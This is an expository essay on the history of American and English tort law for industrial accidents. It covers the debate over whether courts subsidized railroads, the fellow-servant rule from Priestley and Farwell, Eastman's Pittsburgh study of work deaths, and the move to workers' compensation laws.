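In 1977 Posner conceded that the railroads might have received a subsidy after all, but suggested that the benefits they brought to nearby land, the $30 in the example, could have justified it. This shifts the argument from whether there was a subsidy to whether it was justified. The justification is stronger for some victims than for others. A farmer beside the track might have regained in land value part of what he lost in wheat, but a tenant or a passing child owned no land and gained nothing when its price rose.

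In *Twice-Told Tales*, the economist Jenny Wahl (2002) replied directly to Horwitz with the efficiency argument. She says he has to describe the starting point correctly, describe what would have happened otherwise, show that the law then changed substantially in the direction he claims, and show that judges conspired to change it. She thinks he fails at all four.

Her first three demands are reasonable, and Schwartz and Kaczorowski have seriously weakened the subsidy thesis on the first and third. Her last demand is too strict, because judges who read the same books and admired the same railroads could have reached similar results without any agreement. Horwitz needs to show only that they shared a purpose, though that is also hard.

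Wahl proposes that the common law tended toward rules that maximized society's total wealth, rather than rules that transferred wealth from the weak to the strong. Part of her argument concerns transaction costs, the costs of finding people, bargaining with them and holding them to the deal. When these are low, an efficient legal system uses simple all-or-nothing rules, such as strict liability or no liability, because they are cheap to administer and people can bargain around a bad one. When bargaining is expensive, people can't easily get around a bad rule, so a rule that considers the circumstances of each case may be worth the extra expense.

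Some of the nineteenth-century law fits this pattern. Courts held railroads strictly liable for lost freight, where the shipper and the railroad already had a contract. They applied negligence to accidents involving people crossing the tracks, where the railroad could not bargain with everyone who might cross. The near absence of liability to workers would also fit if workers could really bargain over the danger of their jobs.

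Wahl cites a line of research that explains how judges could have produced efficient rules without trying to. Inefficient rules cost the parties more than efficient ones, so parties keep challenging them until a court replaces them. This process can only improve rules that somebody goes to court over. Wahl also says that the subject needs more empirical work, and she credits Horwitz with reminding economists that legal rules affect who gets the money as well as how much there is.

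### The claims nobody brought

Rabin's major reservation about Schwartz starts from the limits of court opinions. Someone who reads every opinion a court issued can learn how it treated the claims that reached it, but not about the people who never sued because they or their lawyers knew the law gave them no claim.

Defective products are his main example. An English decision, *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), stood for the idea that a manufacturer owed duties only to those who had a contract with it, a requirement lawyers call privity. A person who bought a ladder from a general store had a contract with the store, but not with the ladder's maker. The same rule protected the Clutes, who had built the Schuylerville boiler, from liability. American courts made exceptions for imminently dangerous products, but the general rule survived until New York's highest court decided *MacPherson v. Buick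 Motor Co.* in 1916.

Such cases are almost entirely missing from the court opinions Schwartz studied. One reason is that long chains of distribution were still rare, so more people bought directly from whoever made the goods. But Rabin doubts that nineteenth-century saws and ladders were less likely to be defective than modern ones. He thinks most of the people they injured never thought of suing.

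The law protected others besides product makers in this way. Governments and charities had immunities, and so did family members against each other. A guest who fell through a rotten porch had little chance of winning damages from the owner, and a trespasser had even less. Well into the twentieth century, most states allowed no damages for emotional distress unless the defendant's carelessness had led to some physical contact. So the negligence rule could be as demanding as Schwartz says and still apply to a fairly narrow range of cases.

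Rabin attributes these no-duty rules mainly to judges' habits of thought rather than to a wish to subsidize industry, though the rule for products certainly saved manufacturers money. Judges had well-developed ideas about contracts and property but only half-formed ones about torts, so when an accident involved a sale, a job or a piece of land, they applied the contract or property law they knew. Even in 1900 it was far from clear that torts was a coherent field, as Sugarman (2000) points out in *A Century of Change in Personal Injury Law*. The rules also protected churches, husbands and the owners of rotten porches, which supports Rabin's explanation, since judges trying to promote industry would have had little reason to protect them.

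The old categories could also work against business. Railroads owed passengers an unusually high degree of care because they inherited the duties that the common law had placed on innkeepers and carriers. A judge using these categories would favor a railroad over its brakeman but a passenger over the railroad, even with no view about economic growth.

### What happened in the trial courts

Few injured people's cases ever reached an appeals court. Schwartz took no general position on how well appellate opinions reflected trials, but he assumed that precedents had considerable influence on later disputes. Russell thinks historians make this assumption largely because appellate reports are convenient. Every law library has them in bound volumes, while trial records are kept in dusty, moldy courthouse basements.

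The counts he collected from other historians' work and from South Carolina's archives show how rarely anyone brought a tort claim.

| Court | Period | Tort cases |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis Circuit Court | 1820–1865 | 57 of 1,016 civil suits |
| Fairfield District, South Carolina | Spring 1845 | None of more than 100 judgments |
| Chippewa County, Wisconsin | 1854–1864 | 5 of 291 civil suits |
| New York County Supreme Court | 1870 | 32 of 5,102 judgments |
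| New York County Supreme Court | 1910 | 11.8 percent of judgments |
| Alameda County, California | 1880–1910 | 2 percent of all actions (personal injury only) |

These courts spent most of their time on debts. In Charleston, the court most likely to hear claims against South Carolina's pioneering railroad heard only three personal injury suits in its first seven years or so. But the railroad was unsafe. Its first locomotive blew up within six months, injuring four workers and killing one of them, and axles broke often. One passenger sued for $5,000 after a broken axle overturned his car. The jury sided with the railroad, and he owed it $29 in court costs.

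Tort suits' small share of the docket doesn't prove that victims went uncompensated. If creditors were filing thousands of suits, tort suits would be a small share even if every victim sued. It is better to compare the number of tort suits with the number of accidents, and historians have studied both in Alameda County, which includes Oakland.

Friedman's *Civil Wrongs* (1987) examined personal injury suits there and in the nearby federal court from 1880 to 1900. Few accidents led to suits, and most suits were settled or dropped before a jury verdict. Plaintiffs who reached a jury usually won, but Friedman concluded that the system gave most accident victims very little. He blamed legal doctrines that made it hard to recover damages, a system of handling accidents that discouraged claims, particularly from workers, and a culture in which people did not expect much.

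Winning could take a long time. In one Alameda case filed in 1892, the first jury awarded $7,000. The defendant obtained a new trial, and the second jury awarded $6,000. After an appeal, a third trial ended in a verdict of $4,000. The case was then dismissed, presumably because the parties had settled. In another case, a father lost all five of his children when a train struck their wagon. He won $10,000, and the state supreme court upheld the award in 1882.

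*More Civil Wrongs* (Friedman and Russell, 1990) extended this work to every tort suit filed in Alameda County from 1901 to 1910. From 1880 to 1910, people there filed 675 personal injury suits, about 22 a year, and half of them were against railroads, streetcar companies and other common carriers. Russell (2023), in *Blood on the Tracks*, calculates that streetcars alone injured about one in every 331 urban Americans in 1907. At that rate, a city of 100,000 would have had about 300 streetcar injuries a year. The comparison is rough, since suits were becoming more common by the end of the period, but the gap is too wide to come from counting errors.

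Russell's study of California streetcar litigation is gloomier than Friedman's. Few cases went to trial, plaintiffs lost about half their lawsuits, and those who won got very little money. He writes that the trial court "was a flea", measured by the bite it took out of the company. He rejects Schwartz's description of tort law as generous and Posner's description of it as efficient. He agrees with Friedman and Horwitz that the companies paid little, but he sees no deliberate effort to subsidize them.

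The win rate of one half is less informative than it seems. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the two sides usually settle when both can predict the result, so the cases that go to trial are the doubtful ones. Plaintiffs may then win about half of those cases whether or not the law favors them. This also helps explain how Friedman could find that victims won before juries but lost overall. The small number of claims and the small payments are much stronger evidence than the win rate.

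Most of the compensation that was paid never went through a court. Russell found records that had belonged to Harmon Bell, attorney for the county's main streetcar company, and used them to study its claims department. Legal History Blog's *Russell on Models of Dispute Resolution and Street Railway Claims* (2024) gives his main result, which is that people whose claims succeeded there received an average of $127.32. Scholars often picture disputes as a pyramid that narrows smoothly from injuries to claims to lawsuits. Russell compares them to a salmon run, in which most of the fish disappear at each stage. He also thinks it naive to say that victims bargained "in the shadow of the law", because the claims department influenced the bargaining more than the court did.

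Whether an average payment of $127.32 was fair depends on the injuries. It could have been enough if most successful claimants had only bruises and torn coats, but it was disgracefully low if many had lost a leg. The people who never claimed matter more than the size of the average payment, because they received nothing.

### Why so few people sued

The shortage of suits supports the subsidy thesis if the courts' rules caused it, but if it had other causes, the courts may not be responsible for most of it.

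One cause was a rule that had nothing to do with industry. Until some time after 1850, American courts almost never let the parties to a civil case testify, because they had an interest in the result. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and G. Edward White point out that a victim's own account was often the only evidence, and the jury could not hear it. A man hurt on an empty road had no case, however generous the law of negligence might be. Early dockets are therefore weaker evidence of how people felt about their injuries, since people may have felt strongly but had no way to prove their claims.

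The historian Randolph Bergstrom, whose New York figures Russell uses, studied why tort judgments there rose almost twenty-three-fold between 1870 and 1910. He rejected population growth, a rise in accidents, lawyers who worked for a share of the winnings, and changes in legal doctrine as the main cause. Trial judges were giving juries much the same instructions in 1910 as in 1870. Bergstrom concluded that people had changed their minds about who was responsible for injuries. Cultural explanations are hard to test, and he reached this one partly by ruling out the others. But if the number of suits could grow that much while jury instructions barely changed, the wording of the negligence rule can't have been what kept most victims from suing earlier.

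English pollution cases followed a similar pattern. John McLaren found that judges during the Industrial Revolution showed manufacturers little favor and often explained at length why they rejected their excuses. But people whose air and water the factories had ruined seldom sued, because lawsuits were expensive and it was hard to prove which of several chimneys the smoke had come from.

Low claiming rates also undermine Posner's case for efficiency. Suppose a court applies the negligence rule perfectly and makes a railroad without a spark arrester pay for the $40 of wheat per run that an arrester would have saved. If victims collect only a fifth of that, the railroad expects to pay $8. The arrester costs $10, so the railroad does without it. Every appellate opinion could follow the economist's test to the letter, and the railroad would still behave as though it had no liability. (In practice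 it might have other reasons to be careful, such as the cost of burning its own sheds.)

### Which claims survive

The evidence for Horwitz's claim that judges dismantled a general regime of strict liability is weak. Schwartz found no such regime in the judicial opinions he studied or in those Horwitz relied on, and Kaczorowski found that the negligence rule was in place before the factories appeared. The trial records don't support the claim either, because there were too few tort suits in the early decades for any liability rule to have had much practical effect.

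The claim that courts then applied negligence weakly to protect industry also looks doubtful, at least where the victims were strangers or passengers. Schwartz's five states are an odd selection, but they provide far more evidence than *Losee* and *Brown v. Collins*. To revive the claim, a historian would need to read the New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania cases as thoroughly as Schwartz read New Hampshire's.

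The more modest claim that industry paid for only a small part of the harm it did still holds up. No one has measured how small that part was. That would take an estimate of all the losses, including those of people who never complained, and the best records come from one California county after 1880. Railroads were no longer an infant industry in need of help by then, so the records provide little evidence about who financed their early growth.

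The courts' choice of negligence also doesn't fully explain the low payments, since someone who never makes a claim gets nothing under strict liability either. But the choice probably contributed. Victims who didn't have to prove carelessness would have had cheaper cases to bring and more bargaining power with the claims department, so more of them might have claimed, and settled for more. The records can't show how much difference this would have made, because they come from courts that never tried strict liability on a large scale.

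Schwartz treated injured workers as an exception to a generally humane body of law. Russell replied that railroad workers suffered too many of the injuries to be treated as an exception. They disagree about how to describe the law as a whole, but both accept that the courts turned most of these workers away.

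## Who paid for the accidents of industrialization?

The best figures on who bore the cost of industrial accidents cover workers, because several states surveyed what injured men and the families of the dead received. Two early court cases, one English and one American, set the rules for workers' claims.

### A cartload of mutton

In May 1835 an English butcher named Thomas Fowler sent his servant Charles Priestley to market with a cart full of mutton. The driver, another of Fowler's servants, protested that the load was dangerous, and Fowler called him a damned fool. The horses could not start the cart until other employees pushed it. That night the front axle gave way and about 450 pounds of meat fell on Priestley, breaking his thigh and dislocating his shoulder. He spent nineteen weeks at an inn, and his father paid £50 for his care.

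Priestley sued his employer, Fowler, and a jury awarded him £100. Stein (2003), in *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort of Negligence*, calls the case the first known recorded decision in which an employee sued an employer over a work injury. The Court of Exchequer overturned the award in 1837. Its chief judge, Lord Abinger, found no precedent and so felt free to consider the consequences, which alarmed him. He reasoned that if Fowler were liable for the condition of his cart, a footman could sue his master because the coachman was drunk, and a servant could sue because the chambermaid had put him in a damp bed. Abinger added that Priestley probably knew more about the state of the cart than Fowler did, and could have refused to ride on it.

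Lawyers came to treat *Priestley* as the origin of the fellow-servant rule. Stein thinks they were wrong, because nobody in the case blamed a fellow servant; Priestley complained that Fowler himself had overloaded the cart. Stein dates the English rule to an 1850 railway case, *Hutchinson v. York, Newcastle and Berwick Railway*. Either way, *Priestley* is weak evidence of a plan to help industry, since Abinger was concerned with household servants such as cooks and chambermaids. Later English decisions look more deliberate. Stein's *Victorian Tort Liability For Workplace Injuries* (2008) finds that English judges, especially those of the Exchequer, interpreted the law to resist employers' liability.

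### The engineer and the switchman

The American case did involve a railroad. Nicholas Farwell drove engines between Boston and Worcester for $2 a day, more than he had earned as a machinist. In October 1837 a switchman named Whitcomb allegedly left a switch in the wrong position. Farwell's train ran off the track and a wheel crushed his right hand. The railroad denied that Whitcomb had been careless, but agreed to assume he had been so that the court could decide whether Farwell had a claim.

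In *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842), Shaw held that Farwell could not recover from the railroad for an injury caused by a fellow worker's carelessness. An employer had to pay when his employee carelessly injured a stranger, but Shaw reasoned that Farwell's rights depended on his contract with the railroad. The contract did not mention accidents, and Shaw refused to read into it a promise to pay for other workers' mistakes. He thought that a man who takes a job accepts its ordinary risks, including careless coworkers, and that "in legal presumption, the compensation is adjusted accordingly."

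Shaw also argued that workers were better protected by watching each other, reporting bad conduct and quitting if the employer ignored them than by a right to sue. Farwell's lawyer reasonably objected that men in different departments often can't watch each other. An engineer on a moving train can't know what a switchman is doing down the line. Shaw replied that courts could not draw a workable line between departments. Two men at separate fires in a blacksmith's shop may work independently a few feet apart, while ropemakers hundreds of feet apart work on the same rope. He then said that the rule did not depend on workers' ability to protect themselves, so it rested mainly on his argument about contracts and wages.

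One of Shaw's own examples shows how odd the result was. If one company had owned the track and employed Whitcomb, while another owned the trains and employed Farwell, Shaw was inclined to think that Farwell could have sued the track company. He could have sued over the same carelessness with the switch and the same crushed hand, only because he and Whitcomb had different employers.

The fellow-servant rule is easier to call a subsidy than the negligence rule, because the argument compares workers with passengers and doesn't depend on what the law was in 1800. A passenger hurt in the same derailment could have claimed damages, since Shaw said that railroads owed passengers "the strictest responsibility" for the care of everyone they employed. The rule excused the railroad from paying workers for carelessness that it had to pay passengers for. The rule's best defense is that the court took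 nothing away from workers, because no worker had won such a claim before. A South Carolina court had already rejected one in *Murray v. South Carolina Railroad*, which Shaw cited.

Shaw left open whether a railroad would have to pay an engineer injured by a defective engine. He also noted that nobody accused the company itself of negligence or of hiring an unfit switchman.

### What the defenses left

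Later courts required employers to provide a safe workplace, sound equipment, competent coworkers, sensible rules and warnings of danger. A worker who could prove that his employer had failed in one of these duties still had to get past three defenses. *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor 2000) gives examples of each. A miner hurt because a coworker had propped the roof badly would lose under the fellow-servant rule. A streetcar driver who took a turn too fast and hit a wall would lose because of his own carelessness. A steeplejack who tripped and fell would have assumed the risk, since he knew when he took the job that falling was an ordinary danger of the work.

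Most accidents involve a mistake by the victim or a coworker, and in either case the employer had a defense. If nobody had made a mistake, the danger was often a normal part of the job, which was also a defense. Injured workers could therefore win damages mainly when management had carelessly created a danger they had not known about. Some courts expanded liability a little by treating a supervisor's negligence as the employer's own, which helped workers in large firms with many layers of supervision.

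William Landes and Posner later defended the fellow-servant rule as efficient because it gave workers a reason to report dangerous colleagues. Shaw had made the same safety argument, which assumes that workers felt free to complain. Mary Conyngton, a researcher for the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics, interviewed the families of men killed at work in Pennsylvania. Many of the families thought it useless to sue, because the witnesses usually worked for the same employer and feared losing their jobs if they testified. Workers who were too afraid to testify about a death were unlikely to have complained much about dangerous colleagues before it.

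### A year of deaths in Pittsburgh

Nobody knows how many people industrial accidents killed or injured in the decades when courts were making these rules. The federal census did not report accidental deaths until 1850, and it did not separately count deaths on railroads, in mines and from machinery until 1870, according to White's *The Emergence and Doctrinal Development of Tort Law, 1870–1930* (2014). Many victims also regarded injury as fate and saw no reason to report it. By the end of the century, observers believed that American railroads and mines injured people at a much higher rate than European ones.

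Crystal Eastman, a lawyer, made the first systematic count for an industrial district by investigating every work death in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, in the year to June 30, 1907. *Work-Accidents and the Law* (Eastman 1910) reports 526 deaths, including 195 in steel mills, 125 on railroads and 71 in mines. An extract from the book, *On Yearly Deaths in Pittsburgh*, reports that 58 percent of the dead were thirty or younger and that 228 were born in America, contrary to a local belief that nearly all the victims were foreigners. Immigrants did face greater danger in some places. At the South Works steel plant, accidents killed or injured about a quarter of the immigrant workers each year from 1906 to 1910, twice the rate for English speakers, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Progressive Era Investigations*.

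Railroad work was so dangerous that a man could be seriously injured several times and still be considered lucky. One of the pictures in Eastman's book is of "a lucky brakeman", who had suffered seven serious injuries in five years and was still on the job.

Employers paid $100 or less for 53 percent of the married men who were killed and 65 percent of the single men who had been supporting relatives. Eastman counted that amount as no more than the cost of a reasonable funeral. She traced 273 injured men through hospital records. Six of them could never work again. Three of the six received nothing, and the largest payment was $365, or about six months' pay at $15 a week. None of the eleven men who lost an eye received more than $200. The men with temporary injuries lost a total of $37,677 in wages and received $6,719.

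Eastman expected charities to have carried much of the burden, but found that they had hardly been involved. The city buried six of the dead, and she could find only seven other cases in which anyone had asked an organized charity for help. Neighbors and workmates paid for 38 funerals. Among 132 families that she followed for about eighteen months, 55 widows went to work within a year and 22 children left school for jobs. (The dependents of another 149 men were in Europe, and she could learn little about them.)

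One of her cases, with the names changed, is Adam Rogalas, a laborer who died when the floor of a grain warehouse collapsed. A building inspector testified that the supports were obviously inadequate. Rogalas's widow, who had four children and was pregnant with a fifth, refused $400 from the company and sued for $20,000. She took in washing and begged at the door of her church while she waited for the trial, where the judge instructed the jury to find for the company.

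Pittsburgh was fairly typical. Fishback and Kantor collected surveys of deaths at work from several states, mostly taken just before workers' compensation replaced negligence suits. The share of families who got nothing from the employer ranged from 22 percent in Minnesota to 61 percent in Illinois. Including families who got nothing, the average payment was a little over half a year's earnings. At the time of his death, the worker's future wages were worth ten to twenty years' earnings, depending on the interest rate, so employers replaced roughly 3 to 6 percent of what the family lost. In a Pennsylvania survey, two-thirds of the families spent more on the accident than the employer gave them.

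Fishback and Kantor compare the system to a lottery in which a few people won large awards. The postal clerk Eastman calls Robert Reeve was one of the luckier injured workers. A minor collision in a railroad yard injured a bone behind his ear and kept him off work for four weeks. The government paid his full salary, his association paid him $64, and the railroad settled for $250, of which his lawyer took $100.

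### How much of this did the law cause?

The three defenses can't explain all of these losses. Surveys of accident causes attributed between 0.2 and 47.8 percent of cases to the employer. The range is so wide that it mostly shows how hard it was to assign blame, but even at the top figure, a faithfully applied negligence rule with no special defenses would have left more than half of the victims without a claim. Eastman found that the victim's negligence had contributed to less than a quarter of the deaths, once she set aside those who were simply ignorant, very young or physically unfit. Her count contradicted employers who blamed the workers. Many deaths were evidently nobody's fault, or the fault of someone for whose carelessness the law did not hold the employer responsible.

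The rules still mattered, even though few cases reached a verdict. The Stonega Coke and Coal Company in Virginia recorded its lawyers' opinion of each accident from 1916 to 1918. It paid something to all 52 injured men whose claims the lawyers considered strong. It also paid 34 of the 80 whose claims they considered weak, perhaps to keep good workers or avoid the cost of a suit. In Minnesota, families received $1,104 more on average when investigators blamed the employer for a death. They received only $56 less when investigators attributed the death to a normal hazard of the job, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Assumption of risk therefore seems to have mattered less in settlements over deaths than in court.

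A family's compensation also depended on whether it was willing to sue and had the money to wait for a decision. Illinois mining families who sued got $1,429 more than those who didn't, though they may have had the best cases. A final decision could take up to four years, and a widow with small children could seldom afford to wait that long.

Some injured workers did better than the averages suggest. In a 1916 survey from Kansas City, Missouri, permanently injured men who received anything got about 2.3 times their reported losses. But those losses were mainly medical bills and wages missed while off work, so a man could appear overpaid even if he earned less for the rest of his life. Payment records also leave out some of the help workers received. Social History Portal's *Origins of Workers' Compensation*, a review of Fishback and Kantor's book, says railroads routinely rehired workers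 with permanent disabilities.

### Did wages already pay for the risk?

If Shaw was right about wages, the industry bore the cost of its accidents by compensating workers in advance through their pay. These surveys would then leave out the most important payment.

Shaw had little evidence for his presumption that Farwell's wages compensated him for the risk of injury. The parties had agreed that Farwell earned more as an engineer than as a machinist, but the difference could have been payment for skill. Railroads were also so new in the 1830s that neither Farwell nor his employer could have known the odds of losing a hand.

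The economists Fishback and Kantor tested the idea in *“Square Deal” or Raw Deal?* (1992), using wage records from later in the century to compare pay in more and less dangerous industries. For each extra dollar that a Kansas worker could expect to lose through accidents in the mid-1880s, wages were 63 cents higher. In Maine in 1890 they were 38 cents higher, and in California $2.20 higher. They found no extra pay for women in Indianapolis or children in New Jersey, possibly because the risks in those jobs were smaller and varied less. The California figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that the extra pay for dangerous work far exceeded the expected losses from accidents. The spread between the states is also a reason not to rely on any single estimate.

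The evidence is better for railroads, the industry in Shaw's case. Seung-Wook Kim and Fishback studied railroad jobs from 1892 to 1909 and found that wages rose with the risk of death. The increase implied that a worker's life was valued at roughly his lifetime earnings. By 1900, railroads may have been paying for much of the danger to their workers, though nobody has shown that they were in 1842. In coal mining, underground work paid about 14 percent more than similar work on the surface.

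Eastman's figures don't disprove the wage argument, though she thought they did. Just over half of the dead men whose pay she knew had earned less than $15 a week, the minimum that a Pittsburgh family of five needed to stay healthy. This shows that they were poor, but the argument depends on whether they would have earned even less in safer jobs.

Her figures are more damaging to a different part of Shaw's case. Suppose one worker in 500 dies each year, about the rate in manufacturing, and each death costs a family ten years of earnings at $600 a year, or $6,000. The expected loss is $12 per worker per year. At the Kansas rate, dangerous work pays about $7.50 more. If it paid the full $12, the employer would have a good reason to make the job safer, because doing so could save that money. But all 500 workers would receive the same extra pay, while one family would lose $6,000. That family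 would receive no more than the others unless the worker had used the extra pay to buy insurance.

Few workers could buy enough accident insurance. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) reports that only 10 percent of the working households in a federal survey of 1917 to 1919 had an accident policy. Insurers could not tell careful workers from careless ones. If they charged everyone an average price, they risked attracting mainly the people most likely to have accidents, so they raised prices and limited the coverage they sold. Aetna would insure a physician against accidental death for up to $10,000, but its limit for a coal miner could be as low as $250.

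Life insurance was more common. About two-thirds of households had small policies that paid $138 on average, enough for a burial. All life insurance together replaced roughly one year of a typical household's income. Unions and company funds paid death benefits of around $100. Most families had to rely on savings, and as Fishback and Kantor point out, it takes years to save one year's income. So where the extra wages were high enough, they may have compensated workers as a group for the risk, but they did little for the families who suffered the losses.

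### Passengers, strangers and property owners

Passengers had the strongest claims of anyone a railroad injured. Shaw thought that the railroad was in the best position to prevent their injuries and that their fares paid it to do so. A passenger still had to prove some failure of care and then get the company to pay.

People hit by trains at crossings had to prove ordinary negligence, and a judge could overturn a jury's verdict in their favor. In an 1858 case described by American Heritage, the plaintiff's side claimed that a man had died because the railroad failed to ring its bell. Witnesses disagreed about the bell, and the jury believed the plaintiff's witnesses. The judge threw out the verdict, complaining that jurors did not give railroad corporations the same justice as people. According to American Heritage, railroads usually won their cases. Friedman found that plaintiffs usually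 won the cases that reached a jury in Alameda County, but those trials came decades later.

Owners of burned property also generally had to prove negligence, and under rulings like *Ryan* they could lose even after proving it. But unlike workers, they could insure against their losses. Hunt's point about insurance was therefore fair for houses, though it would have been much weaker for coal miners.

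### The families of the dead

For part of the nineteenth century, an accident cost a railroad less if the injured person died than if they lived. The common law in England and various American states gave the dead person's family no claim, on the ground that there was "no mode of estimating compensation for the death of a man".

In the 1840s, Joseph Hewins was riding back to the station with his work crew when a switch tender mistakenly sent their car into the closed door of an enginehouse. He died within a day, leaving his wife, Eliza Ann, with three children. When she sued, the Massachusetts high court ruled that any claim had ended with his death. According to American Heritage, American courts had not clearly accepted this rule before her case.

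In England, Lord Campbell's Act of 1846 let families sue over deaths caused by negligence, and by 1907 every American state had a statute that did the same. Many of these laws capped damages, at $4,000 in Massachusetts, $5,000 in Minnesota and $10,000 in Illinois, though a few state constitutions, including New York's and Pennsylvania's, prohibited caps. Average annual earnings outside farming were about $630 in 1910, so Minnesota's limit came to roughly eight years' pay, less than most breadwinners would have gone on to earn. Fishback and Kantor found, however, that the caps affected payments only in their Minnesota sample, because families elsewhere settled for so much less than the limit.

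The statutes also left employers' defenses in place. Hewins would probably have lost even with a right to sue, because the careless switch tender was her husband's fellow servant. The new laws did more for the families of passengers and strangers than for workers' families.

The table shows what each group faced. In the last column, only the two figures for workers come from surveys. The other entries are estimates based on the rules and on how few accident victims made claims.

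| Victims | Rule they faced | Share of the loss they bore |
|---|---|---|
| Shippers of freight | Strict liability, with narrow exceptions | Probably little |
| Passengers | Negligence, with an unusually high standard of care | Unmeasured, but probably less than strangers |
| People at crossings and in the street | Negligence; their own carelessness could bar the claim | Unmeasured, but probably most |
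| Owners of burned property | Usually negligence; strict liability under some statutes | All of it where the railroad had been careful, though insurance covered some owners |
| Workers with temporary injuries | Negligence, subject to the three employer defenses | About 80 percent of lost wages in Pittsburgh, before counting any extra pay for risk |
| Families of workers killed | At first often no claim; later negligence, subject to the same defenses | About 95 percent of lost wages, before counting extra pay or insurance |
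| Families of passengers and strangers killed | At first often no claim; later negligence, with damages capped in many states | All of it where the bar applied; unmeasured afterward |

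## How and why did the law turn back toward the injured?

Workers had fared worst under the nineteenth-century rules, and they were the first to get better ones, mostly from legislatures. Massachusetts did not cut back the fellow-servant rule until 1887, 45 years after *Farwell*. People injured by defective products waited even longer, until judges rewrote product liability law in the 1960s.

### Cutting back the employers' defenses

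Railroads lost their protection before other employers. Georgia abolished the fellow-servant rule for railroad workers in the 1850s and Iowa did so in 1862, while both states were still building their lines. This timing fits poorly with the theory that lawmakers protected railroads until they could support themselves financially. But most states acted much later, and few changed the law for other industries. *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor 2000) counts seven states in 1900 with general statutes limiting the defenses of employers outside the railroads, and 23 by 1911.

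The early statutes were compromises that gave injured workers better odds of collecting something but took away the chance of a large award. The Massachusetts act of 1887 treated a supervisor's carelessness as the employer's own, but it capped injury damages at $4,000 and required notice of the accident within thirty days. Ohio's Williams Act of 1904 stopped employers from arguing that a man who kept working at an unguarded machine had accepted the danger, but it limited damages to $5,000 for a death and $3,000 for an injury.

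Railroad brakemen had been stepping between moving cars to join them by hand, and many were crushed. In 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required automatic couplers and power brakes on railroads engaged in interstate commerce. It also provided that a worker hurt by illegal equipment had not assumed the risk, even if he knew about the violation and stayed on the job.

The Federal Employers' Liability Act went further. The Supreme Court struck down the first version, passed in 1906, because it also covered workers who were not involved in interstate commerce, so Congress passed a narrower one in 1908. The 1908 act abolished the fellow-servant rule for interstate railroads and replaced contributory negligence with comparative negligence, so a worker's own carelessness reduced his damages instead of barring recovery. An engineer in Farwell's position could now win by proving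 that the switchman had been careless. Railroad workers never moved to workers' compensation as most others did. According to Fishback, negligence law without the three old defenses still governs their injuries.

### A fixed payment instead of a lawsuit

Under workers' compensation, the employer paid for any injury that arose out of the job, regardless of who was at fault, and the worker gave up the right to sue.

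The payments were certain but limited. Under New Jersey's 1911 law, the widow and children of a man killed at work received 45 percent of his wage for up to 300 weeks, plus $100 for the funeral. Fishback and Kantor calculate that a family whose breadwinner had earned the average wage of $14.83 a week would get $6.67 a week for nearly six years. Those payments were worth about two and a half years' pay at the time of his death. The first laws in New York and Washington provided more than five years' pay, and those in Georgia and Virginia about two. Benefits in most states were far below the ten to twenty years of earnings the family had lost. A man who survived his injury typically received up to two-thirds of his wage, after a waiting period of three days to two weeks.

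The formula valued an injury only by the worker's earning power. LAWCHA's *A Roundtable* (2020), on the historian Nate Holdren's book *Injury Impoverished*, criticizes the formula mainly for ignoring the loss of "the very fullness of life."

Employers had tried to make the same trade by private contract, but courts refused to enforce agreements in which workers gave up negligence claims before an accident. Twenty-eight states adopted the same rule by statute. The fear was that workers would sell their claims too cheaply. Courts did let a worker waive his claim after an accident by accepting money from a company relief fund, but this was a poor deal for the employer because men with weak claims took the money while men with strong ones could still sue. A statute could bind everyone in advance and set the amount of compensation.

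New York passed a compulsory compensation law in 1910, covering eight dangerous occupations, after a state commission had studied and condemned the old system. Eastman, who had counted the Pittsburgh deaths, was the commission's secretary. The state's highest court struck the law down on March 24, 1911. Werner (1911), in *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway Co*, praised the commission's work and accepted that the legislature could abolish the fellow-servant rule and contributory negligence. But he held that making a blameless employer pay was "taking the property of A and giving it to B". He argued that if the state could do that, it could also order a rich man to share his property with a poor neighbor.

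Werner relied on the claim that when Americans adopted their constitutions, nobody free of fault had to pay for another person's injury. This was too sweeping. Carriers had long been strictly liable for lost freight, and Werner's own court had imposed strict liability on the canal company in the blasting case. *Ives* took the negligence rule further than any opinion Horwitz complained about. Earl and Doe had defended that rule as good policy, which a legislature could change, but Werner turned it into a property right.

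The day after the decision, a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in Manhattan killed 146 garment workers. New York amended its constitution and passed a new compulsory law in 1913. Most other states avoided the problem by letting employers choose whether to join the compensation system. Employers who refused lost all three defenses, which could be expensive.

In *New York Central R. Co. v. White* (1917), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld New York's second law in a case over the death of a man who guarded tools and materials for a new railroad station. The Court held that a state could change or set aside the common-law rules on workplace accidents, "at least if some reasonably just substitute be provided." New York's law took away employers' defenses and no longer required workers to prove fault, but it also ended the possibility of large verdicts. The Court left open whether a state could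 take away injured people's claims and give them nothing in return.

| Year | Change | Years after *Farwell* |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 | Massachusetts limits the fellow-servant rule | 45 |
| 1893 | Safety Appliance Act | 51 |
| 1908 | Federal Employers' Liability Act, second version | 66 |
| 1911 | Nine states pass general workers' compensation laws | 69 |
| 1917 | The Supreme Court upholds a compulsory law in *White* | 75 |
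| 1948 | Mississippi becomes the last state to pass a law | 106 |

Even then the laws had gaps. Many excluded farm workers, domestic servants and the employees of very small firms, and in 1948 they covered jobs that paid about 78 percent of the country's wages and salaries. The laws at first dealt with accidents, and by 1939 only 23 states paid for any diseases caused by work.

### Why employers agreed

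Historians used to describe workers' compensation as a triumph of labor and reformers over capital, according to a review of Fishback and Kantor's *A Prelude to the Welfare State*. Some evidence supports this view. Jotwell's *Recasting the Workers' Compensation Grand Bargain* traces the American laws to British acts of 1880 and 1897, passed as more British men were getting the vote and unions were becoming more militant. American union membership grew from 868,000 to 2.14 million between 1900 and 1910.

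The American Federation of Labor did not endorse workers' compensation until 1909. Its leaders distrusted government regulation and had wanted to remove employers' legal defenses while keeping workers' right to sue. They changed their minds when they saw that many injured workers still got nothing under the new liability statutes, and that lawyers and insurers took much of what employers paid. The National Association of Manufacturers endorsed workers' compensation in 1911, which suggests that the laws were not a defeat for manufacturers.

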